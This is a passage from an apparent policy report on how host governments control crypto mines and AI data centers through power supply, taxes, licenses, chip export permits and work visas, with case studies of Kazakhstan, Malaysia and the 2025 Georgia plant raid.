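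The graduated tax followed in July 2022 and took effect on January 1, 2023. CoinDesk's *Kazakh Crypto Mining Tax Hike Signed Into Law by President Tokayev* (2022) gives the two ends of the scale: 1 tenge per kilowatt-hour for a miner whose power costs more than 24 tenge, and 25 tenge for one whose power costs less than 1. If *p* is the price of the power and *t* the tax, then with some exceptions

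*t* ≈ 25 − *p*.

A miner's power price and the tax together always come to about 25 tenge, or 5 cents, per kilowatt-hour. A miner that negotiated its price down from 20 tenge to 10 would save nothing, because the tax would rise from about 5 tenge to about 15. The tax therefore removed the main reason for mining in Kazakhstan, which was cheap power. According to PwC's *New package of amendments to the Tax Code* (2022), a miner without a working meter paid the full 25 tenge on top of its power price. Hiding consumption therefore no longer saved money. An AI operator would hardly object to 5 cents, about a third of what a large business customer in Thailand will pay in early 2027, but electricity is a miner's biggest running cost.

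The law *On digital assets in the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2023) made the arrangement permanent. Since April 2023 a miner has needed a license, which lasts three years. One type is for miners that have their own data center, and another is for those that keep their machines in someone else's. Officials can suspend a license for one to six months if the miner breaks any legal requirement, and mining must stop during the suspension. Only a court can revoke a license. Only Kazakh companies and sole traders may mine, so a foreign client that used to ship its machines to a host now has to work through a licensed Kazakh company. That company may do no business other than mining, so it could not convert its halls to AI work without setting up another company.

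Miners may get electricity only within a quota and from a few kinds of source, including renewable plants, imports and their own generators, according to KPMG (2023). The electricity law, as reproduced on zakonpravo.kz, requires KEGOC to calculate the quota for each zone of the grid and publish the surplus or shortage it is based on. Publication limits KEGOC's discretion because a miner can compare its quota with the figures, but it doesn't help a miner when the shortage is real.

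The law also requires miners to sell part of what they mine through exchanges licensed by the Astana International Financial Centre. The share was at least 50 percent in 2024. Morgan Lewis' *Kazakhstan introduces new regulation of digital assets* (2023) reports that it would rise to 75 percent in 2025, but an updated unofficial translation of the law keeps it at 50. Officials wanted this rule to make Astana a center for trading cryptocurrency, not to protect the grid. They also resented that coins mined with Kazakh power had been going straight to Singapore, Switzerland or the United States.

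Under rules dated July 18, 2026, the government began to offer miners secure power in exchange for a share of their coins. The rules reserve 300 MW from one power station for "strategic" miners, who can sign ten-year contracts at a capped price. Each month they hand over 10 percent of the coins left after deducting the cost of electricity and its delivery. A miner that produced $10 million worth of coins and spent $6 million on power would give up $400,000. The scheme is voluntary, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Turns to Strategic Mining to Boost Crypto Reserves* (2026), but applicants must own a site of at least 150 MW.

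The rules protect a miner's quota from one-sided changes unless the miner's own actions cause its consumption to differ from the approved amount by 5 percent or more. The state is thus selling miners the security they lost in 2021. But a miner that wants a larger quota must show that it has equipment that can disconnect its load automatically and is compatible with KEGOC's systems.

The January 2022 cut-off was not coercion as defined at the start, because the shortage was real and KEGOC attached no demand to it. Tokayev's terms and the March draft come closer, since they offered power to miners who did what the government wanted. But the conditions applied to Kazakh and foreign miners alike, and most had an ordinary regulatory purpose. The sales rule is the best evidence that the state used its control over electricity to get something unrelated. Before 2022, a miner with a grid connection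 decided when to run, for whom, and where to send the coins. Afterwards, KEGOC and the licensing authority could decide when it ran, and the state had a say in whom it ran for and where the coins went.

The government also lost little by cutting off the mines. The old surcharge was worth perhaps $13 million a year, and a 35 MW site belonging to the Kazakh company BTC.kz employed only 70 people. In the bargaining model, *K* was small and *G*, several hundred megawatts for homes and factories in winter, was large. An AI site that trained models for a foreign company and served nobody locally would be almost as easy to cut off. If the country's banks and ministries relied on the site, the decision would be much harder.

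### Where the machines went

Kazakhstan's share of world mining had fallen to 13.2 percent by January 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The news site BeInCrypto, citing the data service Hashrate Index, put it at 4 percent in May 2023, with mining capacity down 73 percent to 400 MW. A later IMF assessment gives roughly 13 percent, but it may be repeating the Cambridge figure. The 4 percent figure fits better with what Guest saw in late 2022, when mines across the northeast stood dismantled or abandoned.

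Some foreign owners abandoned their machines, and others moved them abroad. BitFuFu, a mining company backed by the equipment maker Bitmain, abandoned its machines during the rationing of late 2021 and bought new ones, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Miner BIT Mining Ditches Data Center Build in Kazakhstan* (2022). BigBlock Datacenter, co-founded by Sébastien Gouspillou, stayed until a friend in the government warned that the crackdown would go beyond electricity, then drove its machines to Siberia in a small truck. Gouspillou said that many colleagues lost theirs to customs on the way to Russia. Some of Xive's investors shipped their machines to Russia and the United States.

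BIT Mining, which had come from China, abandoned a planned site of up to 100 MW because the power supply was unstable. The company said its machines in other companies' Kazakh data centers "remain in operation and have not been impacted," according to Data Center Dynamics' *Bit Mining abandons plans to build cryptomine data center in Kazakhstan*. This is hard to reconcile with a complete cut-off a few weeks earlier, unless those sites had another source of power or the supply had already returned.

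The Kazakh hosting companies could not leave so easily. BTC.kz sent its clients' machines home and was left with a building, transformers and less than half its staff. Enegix kept its 150 MW site in Ekibastuz running on imported Russian power, which it used from midnight to 8 a.m. and at weekends, or at most 88 of the 168 hours in a week. The cut-off therefore stranded local companies' buildings and electrical equipment, while foreign owners could move their more valuable machines elsewhere.

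### What a day without power costs an AI site

An AI operator would find it harder than BigBlock did to truck its machines elsewhere. A bitcoin machine needs little more than a plug, a fan and an internet connection. BTC.kz ran 10,500 of them on 35 megawatts, about 3.3 kilowatts each, and the machines that the government seized were worth about $2,900 each on average. But Nvidia's GB200 chips come in liquid-cooled cabinets of 72, and each cabinet draws roughly 120 kilowatts and is joined to the others by a dense network. The owner would have to drain and dismantle the system, then find a building with the same cooling and power. US export controls also cover these chips, so moving them to a third country may require permission from the US government.

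An AI operator has two advantages over a bitcoin miner. It can usually sell its chips to another company because they can run many kinds of work, while a bitcoin machine can only mine. It can also redirect its customers over the network to a site in another country if it has spare chips there.

A mining machine that stops for an hour loses only an hour of guesses, because each guess is independent of the last. In a training run, by contrast, each step builds on the one before, and an abrupt loss of power erases whatever exists only in the chips' memory. Operators limit the damage by checkpointing, in which the software regularly saves the model's weights, and the other data it needs to resume, to permanent storage. After a failure, the run goes back to the last save. If the operator saves every 30 minutes, an unannounced cut loses 15 minutes of work on average, plus the time it takes to restart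 the machines.

Frequent short cuts are therefore worse than one long one. If a restart takes two hours, a single ten-hour cut delays the run by 12¼ hours, while ten one-hour cuts delay it by 32½. Rationing like Xive's would be a costly nuisance for a miner but could nearly halt a training run. Having power only on nights and weekends, as Enegix did, would suit training better, since the operator could save the run before each planned stop. It would not suit inference, because most users want answers during the day.

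The 100 MW data center in the Thai example has 50,000 chips that cost $2 billion and have a useful life of four years. Each idle day therefore uses up roughly $1.4 million of chip life ($2 billion ÷ 1,461 days). By comparison, 100 MW of cryptocurrency mines would hold about 30,000 machines worth $86 million.

| One day without power, 100 MW | Cryptocurrency mines | AI site |
|---|---|---|
| Idle hardware, over a four-year life | $60,000 | $1.4 million |
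| Lost income | $140,000 | $6.6 million |

The income figures are only roughly comparable. The figure for mines scales down the association's estimate of $1 million a day across 700 MW, and an industry group has reason to estimate high. The figure for the AI site is the Carnegie study's revenue for a full site, and it doesn't subtract the perhaps $0.3 million the operator would save on electricity at Thai prices. The hardware and income figures for the AI site also overlap, so adding them would count some of the loss twice. Still, a day's outage costs an AI site roughly 20 to 50 times as much as it costs mines of the same size. The eight-day cancellation in KEGOC's memo would cost the AI site about $53 million in revenue.

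### Generators, batteries and the fuel they need

An operator can protect itself by producing or storing its own power. Data centers normally have batteries that last for minutes, long enough to start diesel generators and perhaps to save a checkpoint. Powering a 100 MW site for a day would take 2,400 megawatt-hours of batteries, which would cost $360 million at an assumed $150 per kilowatt-hour. Batteries for eight days would cost $2.9 billion, more than the chips cost.

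Diesel generators use about a quarter of a liter of fuel per kilowatt-hour, so the site would burn 600,000 liters a day, or about 20 tanker trucks' worth. Few operators could store much more than a few days' supply, and the host government controls the fuel imports, the storage permits and the roads. Gas turbines don't need trucks, but they depend on a pipeline that is often run by the state or a company it regulates. Solar panels need no fuel, but they produce on average only about a fifth of their rated capacity, so the site would need about 500 MW of them, as well as batteries for the nights and permits for the land.

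Kazakhstan's miners tried some of these defenses. After losing its site in the south, Xive planned a larger mine in the north, beside a new power station at a gas field, with a long-term contract for the gas. The 2022 tax also covered that sort of arrangement, and miners that generated their own power would pay 10 tenge per kilowatt-hour, or 1 tenge if the power was renewable. By September 2026 the government itself wanted miners to run on surplus gas from oil fields, according to Euronews' *Kazakhstan wants crypto miners to use power generated by excess oil field* (2026). At 10 tenge per kilowatt-hour, the tax would cost a 100 MW site about $18 million a year. That is less than three days' revenue for the AI site in the example, so its operator would gladly pay it to avoid depending on the grid.

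The operator would mostly gain time. KEGOC could stop a mine from a control room, but to stop a site with its own turbines, a government would have to block the fuel or withdraw the generating license. With a few days' fuel stored, the operator could finish saving its work, move customers elsewhere and appeal to its home government. The host would also lose its best excuse, a power shortage, which it can plausibly blame when it disconnects a large customer in winter. A site that makes its own electricity puts little strain on the grid, so cutting off its fuel would look much more like a threat.

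## Malaysia, 2025 and 2026: approvals, chip permits and pressure from Washington

Malaysia controls data centers mainly through approvals. In the southern state of Johor, next to Singapore, officials decide which sites developers may build and how they may cool them. Since July 2025 the federal government has also required a permit to send US-made AI chips out of the country. In November 2026 it told data center operators to stop serving seven companies that the United States had put on a trade blacklist. The US government controlled the supply of chips, but the sites were outside its territory, it did not own them, and the main landlords, tenants and customers involved were not American.

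### Building permission, water and power in Johor

A developer in Johor deals with several authorities. The state government controls land and changes in land use, and the local council grants planning permission and approves building plans. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional, provides the grid connection, and a licensed water company supplies water. The Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA), a federal agency, approves projects for tax incentives. In 2024 Johor added a committee to vet data center applications.

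Lee Ting Han, the Johor official responsible for investment, said in November 2024 that the committee had rejected nearly 30 percent of applications in about five months. A year later Mohd Jafni Md Shukor, who oversees local government in the state, said Johor was no longer approving "Tier 1" and "Tier 2" data centers because they used too much water for cooling. Engineers normally use those tiers to grade how well a site is protected against breakdowns, not how it is cooled, so a site above Tier 2 could still use a lot of water.

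Evaporative cooling uses about 1.8 liters of water per kilowatt-hour the computers use, by a common industry average. A 100 MW site at full load uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, so it would need about 4.3 million liters of water. A closed system that releases heat to the outside air needs very little water but more electricity, especially in a hot climate. If it needed 10 percent more, the site would draw another 10 MW from the grid. Limiting water can therefore worsen the power shortage.

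Malaysia has 117 approved data center projects, some running and some under construction, with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). The country's current data center capacity is about 1,400 MW, roughly a seventeenth of that. As in Thailand, some of the demand may never appear. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators sign up for more electricity than they need to lock in the price, and that the profit from this can exceed the penalty for leaving it unused. Thailand responded to its own queue with a deposit and a plan for a special electricity price, while Johor relied more on refusals.

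A developer that Johor turns down can redesign the cooling and reapply, or it can try another state, though that may be getting harder. *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data center build-out* (Jim and Azhar, 2026) reports that protests over a complex at Johor's southern tip were the first of their kind in the country, and that the burden on communities has become a political issue in Selangor, the richest and most populous state.

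Refusals like these are ordinary planning decisions that protect water and power for residents. As in Thailand, a rejected applicant has no running machines to lose. Johor could use the same approvals to coerce a company that had already built there, for example by delaying an expansion until the company granted a favor, but its stated reasons for refusing have been about resources.

### The chip permit and the proposed monitoring law

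In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export US-made high-performance AI chips or move them through the country to another country. The ministry acted under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, Malaysia's export control law, and told companies to give at least 30 days' notice of such shipments. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the controls as a response to pressure from Washington, which wanted to stop the chips from reaching China.

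The permit covers only chips that leave Malaysia. The country requires no license to import AI chips and does not make data centers disclose their end users (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). A company in China could therefore rent chips in Johor over the internet without any chip crossing a border. Much of this business goes through "neoclouds," companies that specialize in selling remote access to AI chips, often from rented space in someone else's data center. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia's contracts are stricter than Malaysian law. They require its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to do no more than 49 percent of their business with Chinese ones.

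The permit also weakens the position of a company that owns chips in Malaysia. When Kazakhstan cut off its cryptocurrency mines, some foreign owners trucked their machines to Russia. The owner of American AI chips in Johor would need the government's permission to move them abroad. Malaysia introduced the rule to stop smuggling, but a future government in an unrelated dispute with an operator could delay the permit and keep the chips in the country.

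The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 12, 2026, that Malaysia was considering a law to let the government monitor data center operations, including the use of high-performance chips. Officials wanted companies applying to build data centers to disclose the operator, the location and the number of AI chips they would bring in. Reuters did not mention a bill, draft text or timetable.

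The disclosures that Johari listed also leave out the customers. If a ministry knew that a building held 10,000 chips, it could notice when 2,000 went missing, but it would not know whether a bank in Kuala Lumpur or an AI laboratory in Hangzhou was using the other 8,000. These disclosures would help enforce the export permit, but they would not show who was using the chips, which was the question Washington took up a few days later.

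### The American rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies since 2022, but it had not stopped those companies from renting the same chips in other countries. On November 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, released a rule to close this gap, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19, although the agency is still accepting comments.

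The rule requires a US license in two situations, the first of which depends on the customer. A supplier needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based there. A site also needs a license if it takes on such customers after receiving its chips. Sites that were already serving them have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get one. The penalty in the rule's summary for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions." The requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what to show people in online shops and on social media.

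Suppliers now need the second license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because the agency sees a high risk that the chips will go elsewhere. Companies based in the United States, and their foreign subsidiaries, are exempt if the supplier files certain reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to its Johor site without this license, while shipments to a Malaysian competitor require one.

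In the rule, the Commerce Department also warns governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, more license requirements, a lower status in the export control system, or blacklisting of the people and companies involved. Malaysia therefore had to consider its wider trade with the United States as well as its chips.

American officials describe the rule as a matter of national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) argues that remote access should not become a way around existing limits on physical shipments. The position is coherent, since a model trained on chips in Johor is as useful to its owner as one trained on the same chips in Shanghai.

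### Two weeks in which Malaysia changed its position

The case centered on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based neocloud that US and Singaporean authorities were investigating over claims that it had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed and its Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, came under intense scrutiny in early November.

On November 10 Johari said Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign government had made a formal request. On November 12 he added that he could not "see what law" would apply if the company had bought chips to use in data centers. The ministry partly corrected him the next day, saying it had not cleared any company and was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved chips out of the country, but that Malaysia would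 cooperate if asked.

After the American rule came out, Johari said on November 18 that data center operators should comply with it and that it would give investors "clear direction." He promised to inform all 117 approved projects once Washington had communicated the requirements. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) reports that he was also asking American officials how the licenses would work and what the rule meant for data centers that serve third parties. He still had no evidence that a tenant had re-exported chips illegally, and he wanted to see the shipping documents first. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We cannot simply accuse." The same Reuters report says that Malaysia was by then investigating Speedmatrix.

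On November 24, Malaysian time, the United States added Megaspeed and six related companies, including Speedmatrix, to its Entity List, which bars them from acquiring AI chips and other sensitive technology without a license. The Malaysian ministry immediately told MIDA to notify data center operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The notice went beyond the Entity List's restrictions on purchases, since renting out floor space and electricity does not involve selling chips.

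News organizations differed on how binding the notice was. Malaysiakini's *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* (2026) calls it an order, while Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, an AFP report, says Malaysia "urged" operators to act. The ministry threatened action against anyone who had broken a law, but its minister had said 12 days earlier that he could not see which law applied to Speedmatrix. An operator would have good reason to obey either way, because MIDA also decides whether its next project gets a tax incentive.

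Malaysia had no new law and, by its minister's account on November 18, no new evidence of smuggling. The main change was that the United States now had a rule and a blacklist, and had warned countries that tolerated evasion. The timing suggests that Malaysia was using its authority over data centers to carry out an American policy. The ministry's explanation, that Malaysia would not let itself become a channel for getting around export controls, is compatible with this.

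American pressure on Malaysia is closer to coercion than anything Malaysia did to the operators. The warning in the American rule looks like a threat under the EU regulation's test, because it sets out penalties for governments that fail to prevent evasion. A legitimate concern would count in Washington's favor, and keeping military uses of AI from a rival is plausibly one. Malaysia made a clear demand in its notice to operators but stated no penalty for refusing.

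DayOne, a Singapore-based data center company that leased 18 MW to Speedmatrix, acted quickly. It began telling lenders on November 24 that it was ending the contract, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. It is hard to know how much the Malaysian notice contributed to this decision. DayOne hopes to sell shares in the United States and depends on its lenders, so the blacklist alone might have been enough to make it end the contract. A Malaysian banker told Teoh that "no lender will touch" a company once the United States starts to investigate it.

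Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Its chairman, James Tan Yong Pong, said that it takes American export law extremely seriously and welcomes appropriate government scrutiny.

### A Malaysian building, a Chinese customer and American chips

A second dispute concerned YTL Power, a Malaysian company with a data center campus in Johor. A New York Times report linked the Chinese technology company Alibaba to Nvidia chips in Johor, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026). YTL replied that reports connecting it with the transfer of chips to Chinese customers were "completely untrue." It rents space, power, cooling and connectivity to customers including large American cloud companies, and it said these services comply with Malaysian law and US trade controls.

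Alibaba opened two data centers in Johor in June, according to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026). It also appears often in Megaspeed's internal records. Reuters reviewed about $13.3 billion of Megaspeed's deals from 2024 and 2025, and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that a Singapore unit of Alibaba had put down billions of dollars in refundable deposits and signed agreements for systems built on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and for computing capacity through 2028. Other contracts in the records, worth about $300 million, were for cloud services between Megaspeed's own Singaporean and Malaysian subsidiaries.

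These records are evidence of large rental deals, not of chip smuggling into China. Before November 19 a Chinese company could generally rent American chips in Malaysia without breaking US export rules. The deals show how many companies can stand between a customer and a machine. A Chinese parent's Singapore unit can contract with a Singapore neocloud, whose Malaysian subsidiary rents space from a landlord. The landlord may know only that subsidiary. This is presumably why the American rule covers indirect access and takes the ultimate parent into account.

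In a statement carried by Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China* (2026), YTL argues that it is unaffected because the rule is aimed at companies that import chips and those that sell computing services to Chinese customers. The argument is plausible for a landlord that never touches its tenants' machines. But the rule requires data centers to investigate their customers. If a site starts to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, even indirectly, the rule places the duty to get a license on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer." American officials could read "owner" to include the landlord. Even if the rule does not apply to YTL, the company still needs tenants who can get chips.

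The table applies the five decisions that make up effective control to a simplified case. A Malaysian company owns the building, a neocloud owns the American chips inside it, and a large Chinese company rents the computing power to train models.

| Decision | Before the November rule | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the machines run | The neocloud, as long as the landlord and the utility supply power | The same companies, but Malaysia can tell the landlord to stop hosting a blacklisted neocloud, and new chips need a US license |
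| Who uses them | The neocloud, within Nvidia's 49 percent limit on Chinese business | Washington has to approve the Chinese customer |
| What runs on them | The Chinese customer | Still the customer, but training models requires a license and running a shop's recommendations does not |
| Who has physical and administrator access | The neocloud's staff, with remote access for the customer | The same, but the data center has to find out who is behind each customer |
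| Who gets the income | The landlord collects rent, the neocloud collects fees and Malaysia collects taxes | The same parties, if they can keep or replace the customer |

The United States gains a veto over who uses the machines and some influence over the work they do, but it cannot run them, inspect them at will or collect the income. If Washington refuses a license, the Chinese company loses its computing power, the neocloud loses a customer, and the landlord may lose a tenant. Malaysia may lose tax revenue and some freedom to decide whom its data centers serve.

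Neither government could have enforced this as easily alone, because each depends on the other for part of the threat, Malaysia more so than the United States. American officials cannot enter a data center in Johor and shut down its servers. Malaysia can put pressure on the landlord but cannot supply replacement chips to those who comply.

### What it costs to comply

A tenant that loses its space has few good ways to move or sell its chips. If Speedmatrix had filled its 18 MW with chips like those at OpenAI's Abilene site, it would have about 9,000 of them, worth $360 million at the $40,000 per chip assumed in the Thai example. If the chips last four years, they would lose about $250,000 in value each day they sat idle. Speedmatrix would need a Malaysian permit to send them abroad and an American license to sell them to a Malaysian company. An American company operating in Malaysia would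 probably be the easiest buyer, because the rule exempts such companies from the destination license.

For an operator that still has a choice, the cost of complying depends largely on how quickly it can replace its Chinese customers. If a company owns both a 100 MW building and the chips inside, and earns half its revenue from China, those customers bring in about $100 million a month, based on the Carnegie study's figure of nearly $200 million for a full site. If replacing them took six months, complying would cost about $600 million. Refusing could cost more if it meant the company would never get new American chips. The study estimates the lifetime value of a 100 MW site at roughly $10 billion, so if half of that comes after the first set of chips wears out, the company would lose $5 billion.

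In the bargaining model, the company should comply if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 12 percent ($600 million ÷ $5 billion). If replacing the customers took two years, complying would cost $2.4 billion and the threshold would rise to 48 percent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why two companies might respond differently to the same rule.

People in the industry disagree about how easy replacement would be. A banker told Teoh that data center companies say demand still exceeds supply, and YTL expects demand for its space to keep growing. A Shanghai-based source told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity customers have signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen." All of them may have commercial reasons for their views. Lenders' behavior is better evidence. Bankers told Teoh in mid-November that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian projects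 had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months.

Businesses have mostly complained about uncertainty and cost. Companies will have to hire lawyers, investigate customers and wait for licenses. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that the rule also exposes projects that depend on Chinese demand, at a time when investors were already questioning the industry's financing and returns. YTL Power lost an eighth of its market value, about $1.4 billion, in the week of November 10, before the rule came out, as investors tried to guess how much of its business came from Megaspeed. Sites that serve online shops and social media are less exposed because of the exemption for recommender systems.

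Malaysia had its own reasons to cooperate with Washington. Data centers and cloud services made up 35 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or about $30 billion. The United States was the largest foreign investor across all industries, with about 60 billion ringgit ($15 billion), compared with about 38 billion each from China and Singapore. Many of the approved data centers would be largely empty without American chips, which Johari called strategic assets. Malaysia risks losing Chinese customers if it complies, but it could lose both the chips and some of its other trade with the United States if it refuses.

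As a site's chips age, the United States gains leverage over it and the host government loses some. The United States cannot easily take back chips that are already running, so restricting future exports hurts an operator most when it needs to replace them. A neocloud with new Blackwell chips could ignore the February deadline and keep earning for several years if its landlord, lenders and the Malaysian government let it. Malaysia's notice to landlords matters because it can affect machines that an export ban no longer reaches.

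## Visas and local hiring quotas: the 2025 immigration raid on a Korean-built plant in Georgia

A host government also decides which foreigners may enter the country and what work they may do there. On September 4, 2025, US agents raided an unfinished battery factory in Ellabell, Georgia, and detained 475 people, 317 of them South Korean. The factory is a joint venture between the South Korean carmaker Hyundai and battery maker LG Energy Solution. The raid was immigration enforcement, not a demand on the owners. It is relevant to data centers because it shows roughly how much it hurts a complex plant to lose hundreds of foreign specialists shortly before opening.

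### The raid and the delay

The agents had a warrant to search for evidence of unlawful employment. *OPERATION LOW VOLTAGE*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Georgia, describes the aims as reducing illegal employment and protecting unauthorized workers from exploitation. ICE (2025), the federal immigration enforcement agency, said that foreign investors could bring in workers for building projects if they did it "the legal way." Three days after the raid, President Trump asked foreign companies to hire and train Americans, and promised to let them bring in specialists quickly and legally. But he was addressing all foreign investors, and there is no public evidence that officials made the workers' release depend on anything Hyundai or LG did.

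Of the 317 Koreans detained, 170 had entered under ESTA, the online authorization for short visits without a visa, and 146 had B-1 business or B-2 tourist visas, according to The Korea Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix cut ESTA trips to U.S. after mass detentions*. One had a work permit. Asia News Network's *Visa clash overshadows Korean role in building American factories, creating new jobs* (2025) reports that only 47 worked for LG Energy Solution and the others for partner companies.

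Some of the detained Koreans may have been doing permitted work, although the US Attorney's office said everyone the agents had identified was working unlawfully. The Koreans were installing machinery and training American colleagues, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). On September 30, US officials told Seoul that B-1 and ESTA travelers may install, service and repair equipment bought overseas (The Korea Times, *US pledges to install Seoul desk to address visa issues*, 2025). The search warrant named four people, none of them among the Korean detainees (Han, *Over 300 Korean workers take legal action against US gov't*, 2026). A year later, prosecutors had charged nobody, and the authorities have never explained publicly what each person was doing wrong.

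South Korea's foreign minister negotiated the release with the US secretary of state. A chartered plane flew 316 of the Koreans and 14 foreign colleagues to South Korea on September 12 (South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *316 Korean Nationals to Arrive in Korea on September 12*, 2025). The US deputy secretary of state then visited Seoul and, according to the Korean account in Fortune (2025), promised that the workers would face no disadvantage if they returned to the United States. Some have since gone back to American battery plants on the same B-1 visas.

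Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, estimated the construction delay at "minimum two to three months" because most of the people who could replace the workers were outside the United States (CBS News, *Hyundai CEO says immigration raid will delay Georgia battery plant's construction*). Work had resumed by mid-October, about six weeks after the raid (Lokmat Times, *LG Energy Solution resumes U.S. plant construction after detention ordeal*, 2025).

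The plant's total delay is less clear. It was due to open in late 2025. In April 2026, Muñoz said it would open that month and that the company had caught up and was "launching on time." But in September, Nam (2026) reported in *LG, Hyundai distance themselves from workers' legal actions over Georgia raid* that the plant was only recently complete and would start mass production by the end of the year. The April opening was probably a limited start. A six-week stoppage can hardly explain a year's delay, so Muñoz's first estimate is the best available measure of the raid's effect.

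The plant cost $4.3 billion. If the owners had already spent nearly all of that and their cost of capital was 8 percent a year, each month of delay cost them about $29 million. A delay of two to three months would have cost them $57 million to $86 million, or roughly $180,000 to $270,000 for each Korean the agents detained, many times what a technician earns in that time.

The raid also affected companies that agents had not raided. LG suspended all ESTA travel to the United States, and the chipmaker SK hynix limited such trips to two weeks, with at least a month between them. *Georgia Hyundai ICE Raid* (Kang, 2026) reports that a year later Korean companies were sending fewer people and hiring more locally, but were still short of skilled workers. They had moved toward what Trump wanted, though he had not explicitly threatened them.

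### What Seoul obtained

In December 2025 the US embassy in Seoul formally opened a desk for Korean companies that invest in the United States. Large investors now discuss their staffing needs with the embassy and file group applications that include subcontractors, who used to apply separately and often faced stricter checks. Officials also write the employer's name and the project's expected completion date on each worker's B-1 visa, according to The Korea Times' *US Embassy in Korea launches dedicated desk to support corporate travelers* (2025). These changes gave the companies some certainty and the US government more information about who would be working at each site.

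The number of B-1 and B-2 visas issued to Koreans rose from a monthly average of 1,212 in 2025 to 2,027 in January and February 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US issuance of nonimmigrant visas for Koreans falls by 8%* (2026). Part of the increase may come from travelers who would once have used ESTA.

Only Congress can create a separate visa for South Korean specialists, and it has not done so. A pending bill would provide up to 15,000 visas a year, but lawmakers have introduced versions of it for more than a decade. South Korea's embassy has lobbied Republicans whose constituencies have Korean investment. Kim Gunn, a South Korean opposition lawmaker and former diplomat, doubts that this will bring quick results (Son, 2026, *S. Korean Embassy to US woos Trump allies*).

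The South Korean government has also used its promise to invest $350 billion in the United States as leverage. Of that, $150 billion is for shipbuilding, and Nam (2026), in *Korea seeks dedicated US visa quota for shipbuilding workers*, reports that Seoul now describes a visa quota for shipyard workers as one of its conditions for carrying out that part. In the bargaining model, this raises *K*, the host's cost of keeping specialists out. Hyundai and LG have been more cautious. More than 300 of the workers have begun filing claims against US agencies, but neither company has taken part, perhaps partly because both will need more visas from the same government.

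### Which specialists a data center needs

A data center needs foreign specialists mostly in the months before it opens. The figures below are rough estimates for a 100 MW AI site in a country with a capable building industry but little experience with AI hardware.

| Phase | People on site at the peak | Foreign specialists among them | What the specialists do there | What a team abroad can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
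| Construction | 1,000 to 2,000 | 30 to 100 | Supervise high-voltage and liquid-cooling work | Design, purchasing, checking drawings |
| Commissioning | 150 to 300 | 40 to 80 | Start up and test generators, cooling, chips and network | Configure software, analyze test results |
| Operation | 80 to 150 | 5 to 20 | Lead repairs, train local staff, handle rare faults | Run jobs, update software, manage accounts, watch for faults |

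The stage that most resembles the work in Georgia is commissioning, when engineers switch on each system, test it under load and fix what fails. The equipment makers' own technicians hold much of the knowledge, and another company's staff may lack the training or the maker's authorization to replace them. An engineer in California can detect a faulty cable over the network, but somebody in the building has to replace it.

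Based on the Carnegie study's estimate of the cost of delay, opening three months late would cost the site about $136 million. If the delay came from missing 60 commissioning specialists, the cost would be about $2.3 million per person, roughly eight times the upper figure for Georgia. The comparison is loose because the Georgia calculation counts only the cost of capital, but a government can do a lot of damage by delaying a few dozen visas during commissioning.

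Losing the foreign staff of a working site would do less damage at first. Meta's account of a 54-day training run in 2024 implies that about 6 percent of chips fail in a year, or about eight a day at a site with 50,000 chips. Over three months, about 750 would fail. Chips sit in trays of four, so if nobody made repairs and each failure disabled a whole tray, the site would lose about 6 percent of its capacity by the end and 3 percent on average, or about $18 million in revenue. Local technicians could do most of the replacements. A rare fault that nobody on site knows how to fix, such as a cooling failure, is the greater danger because it could stop a whole hall.

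The operator needs local staff anyway, because it has to fill many posts day and night. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,800 of them, so each round-the-clock post takes about five people, and 20 posts would take about 100.

### Why short permits give the host a stronger hold

Suppose that a site has 20 foreign specialists and that their permits expire at evenly spaced times. The government stops renewing them.

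| Time since renewals stopped | Specialists left with six-month permits | Specialists left with four-year permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 17 | 20 |
| 3 months | 10 | 19 |
| 6 months | 0 | 17 or 18 |
| 12 months | 0 | 15 |

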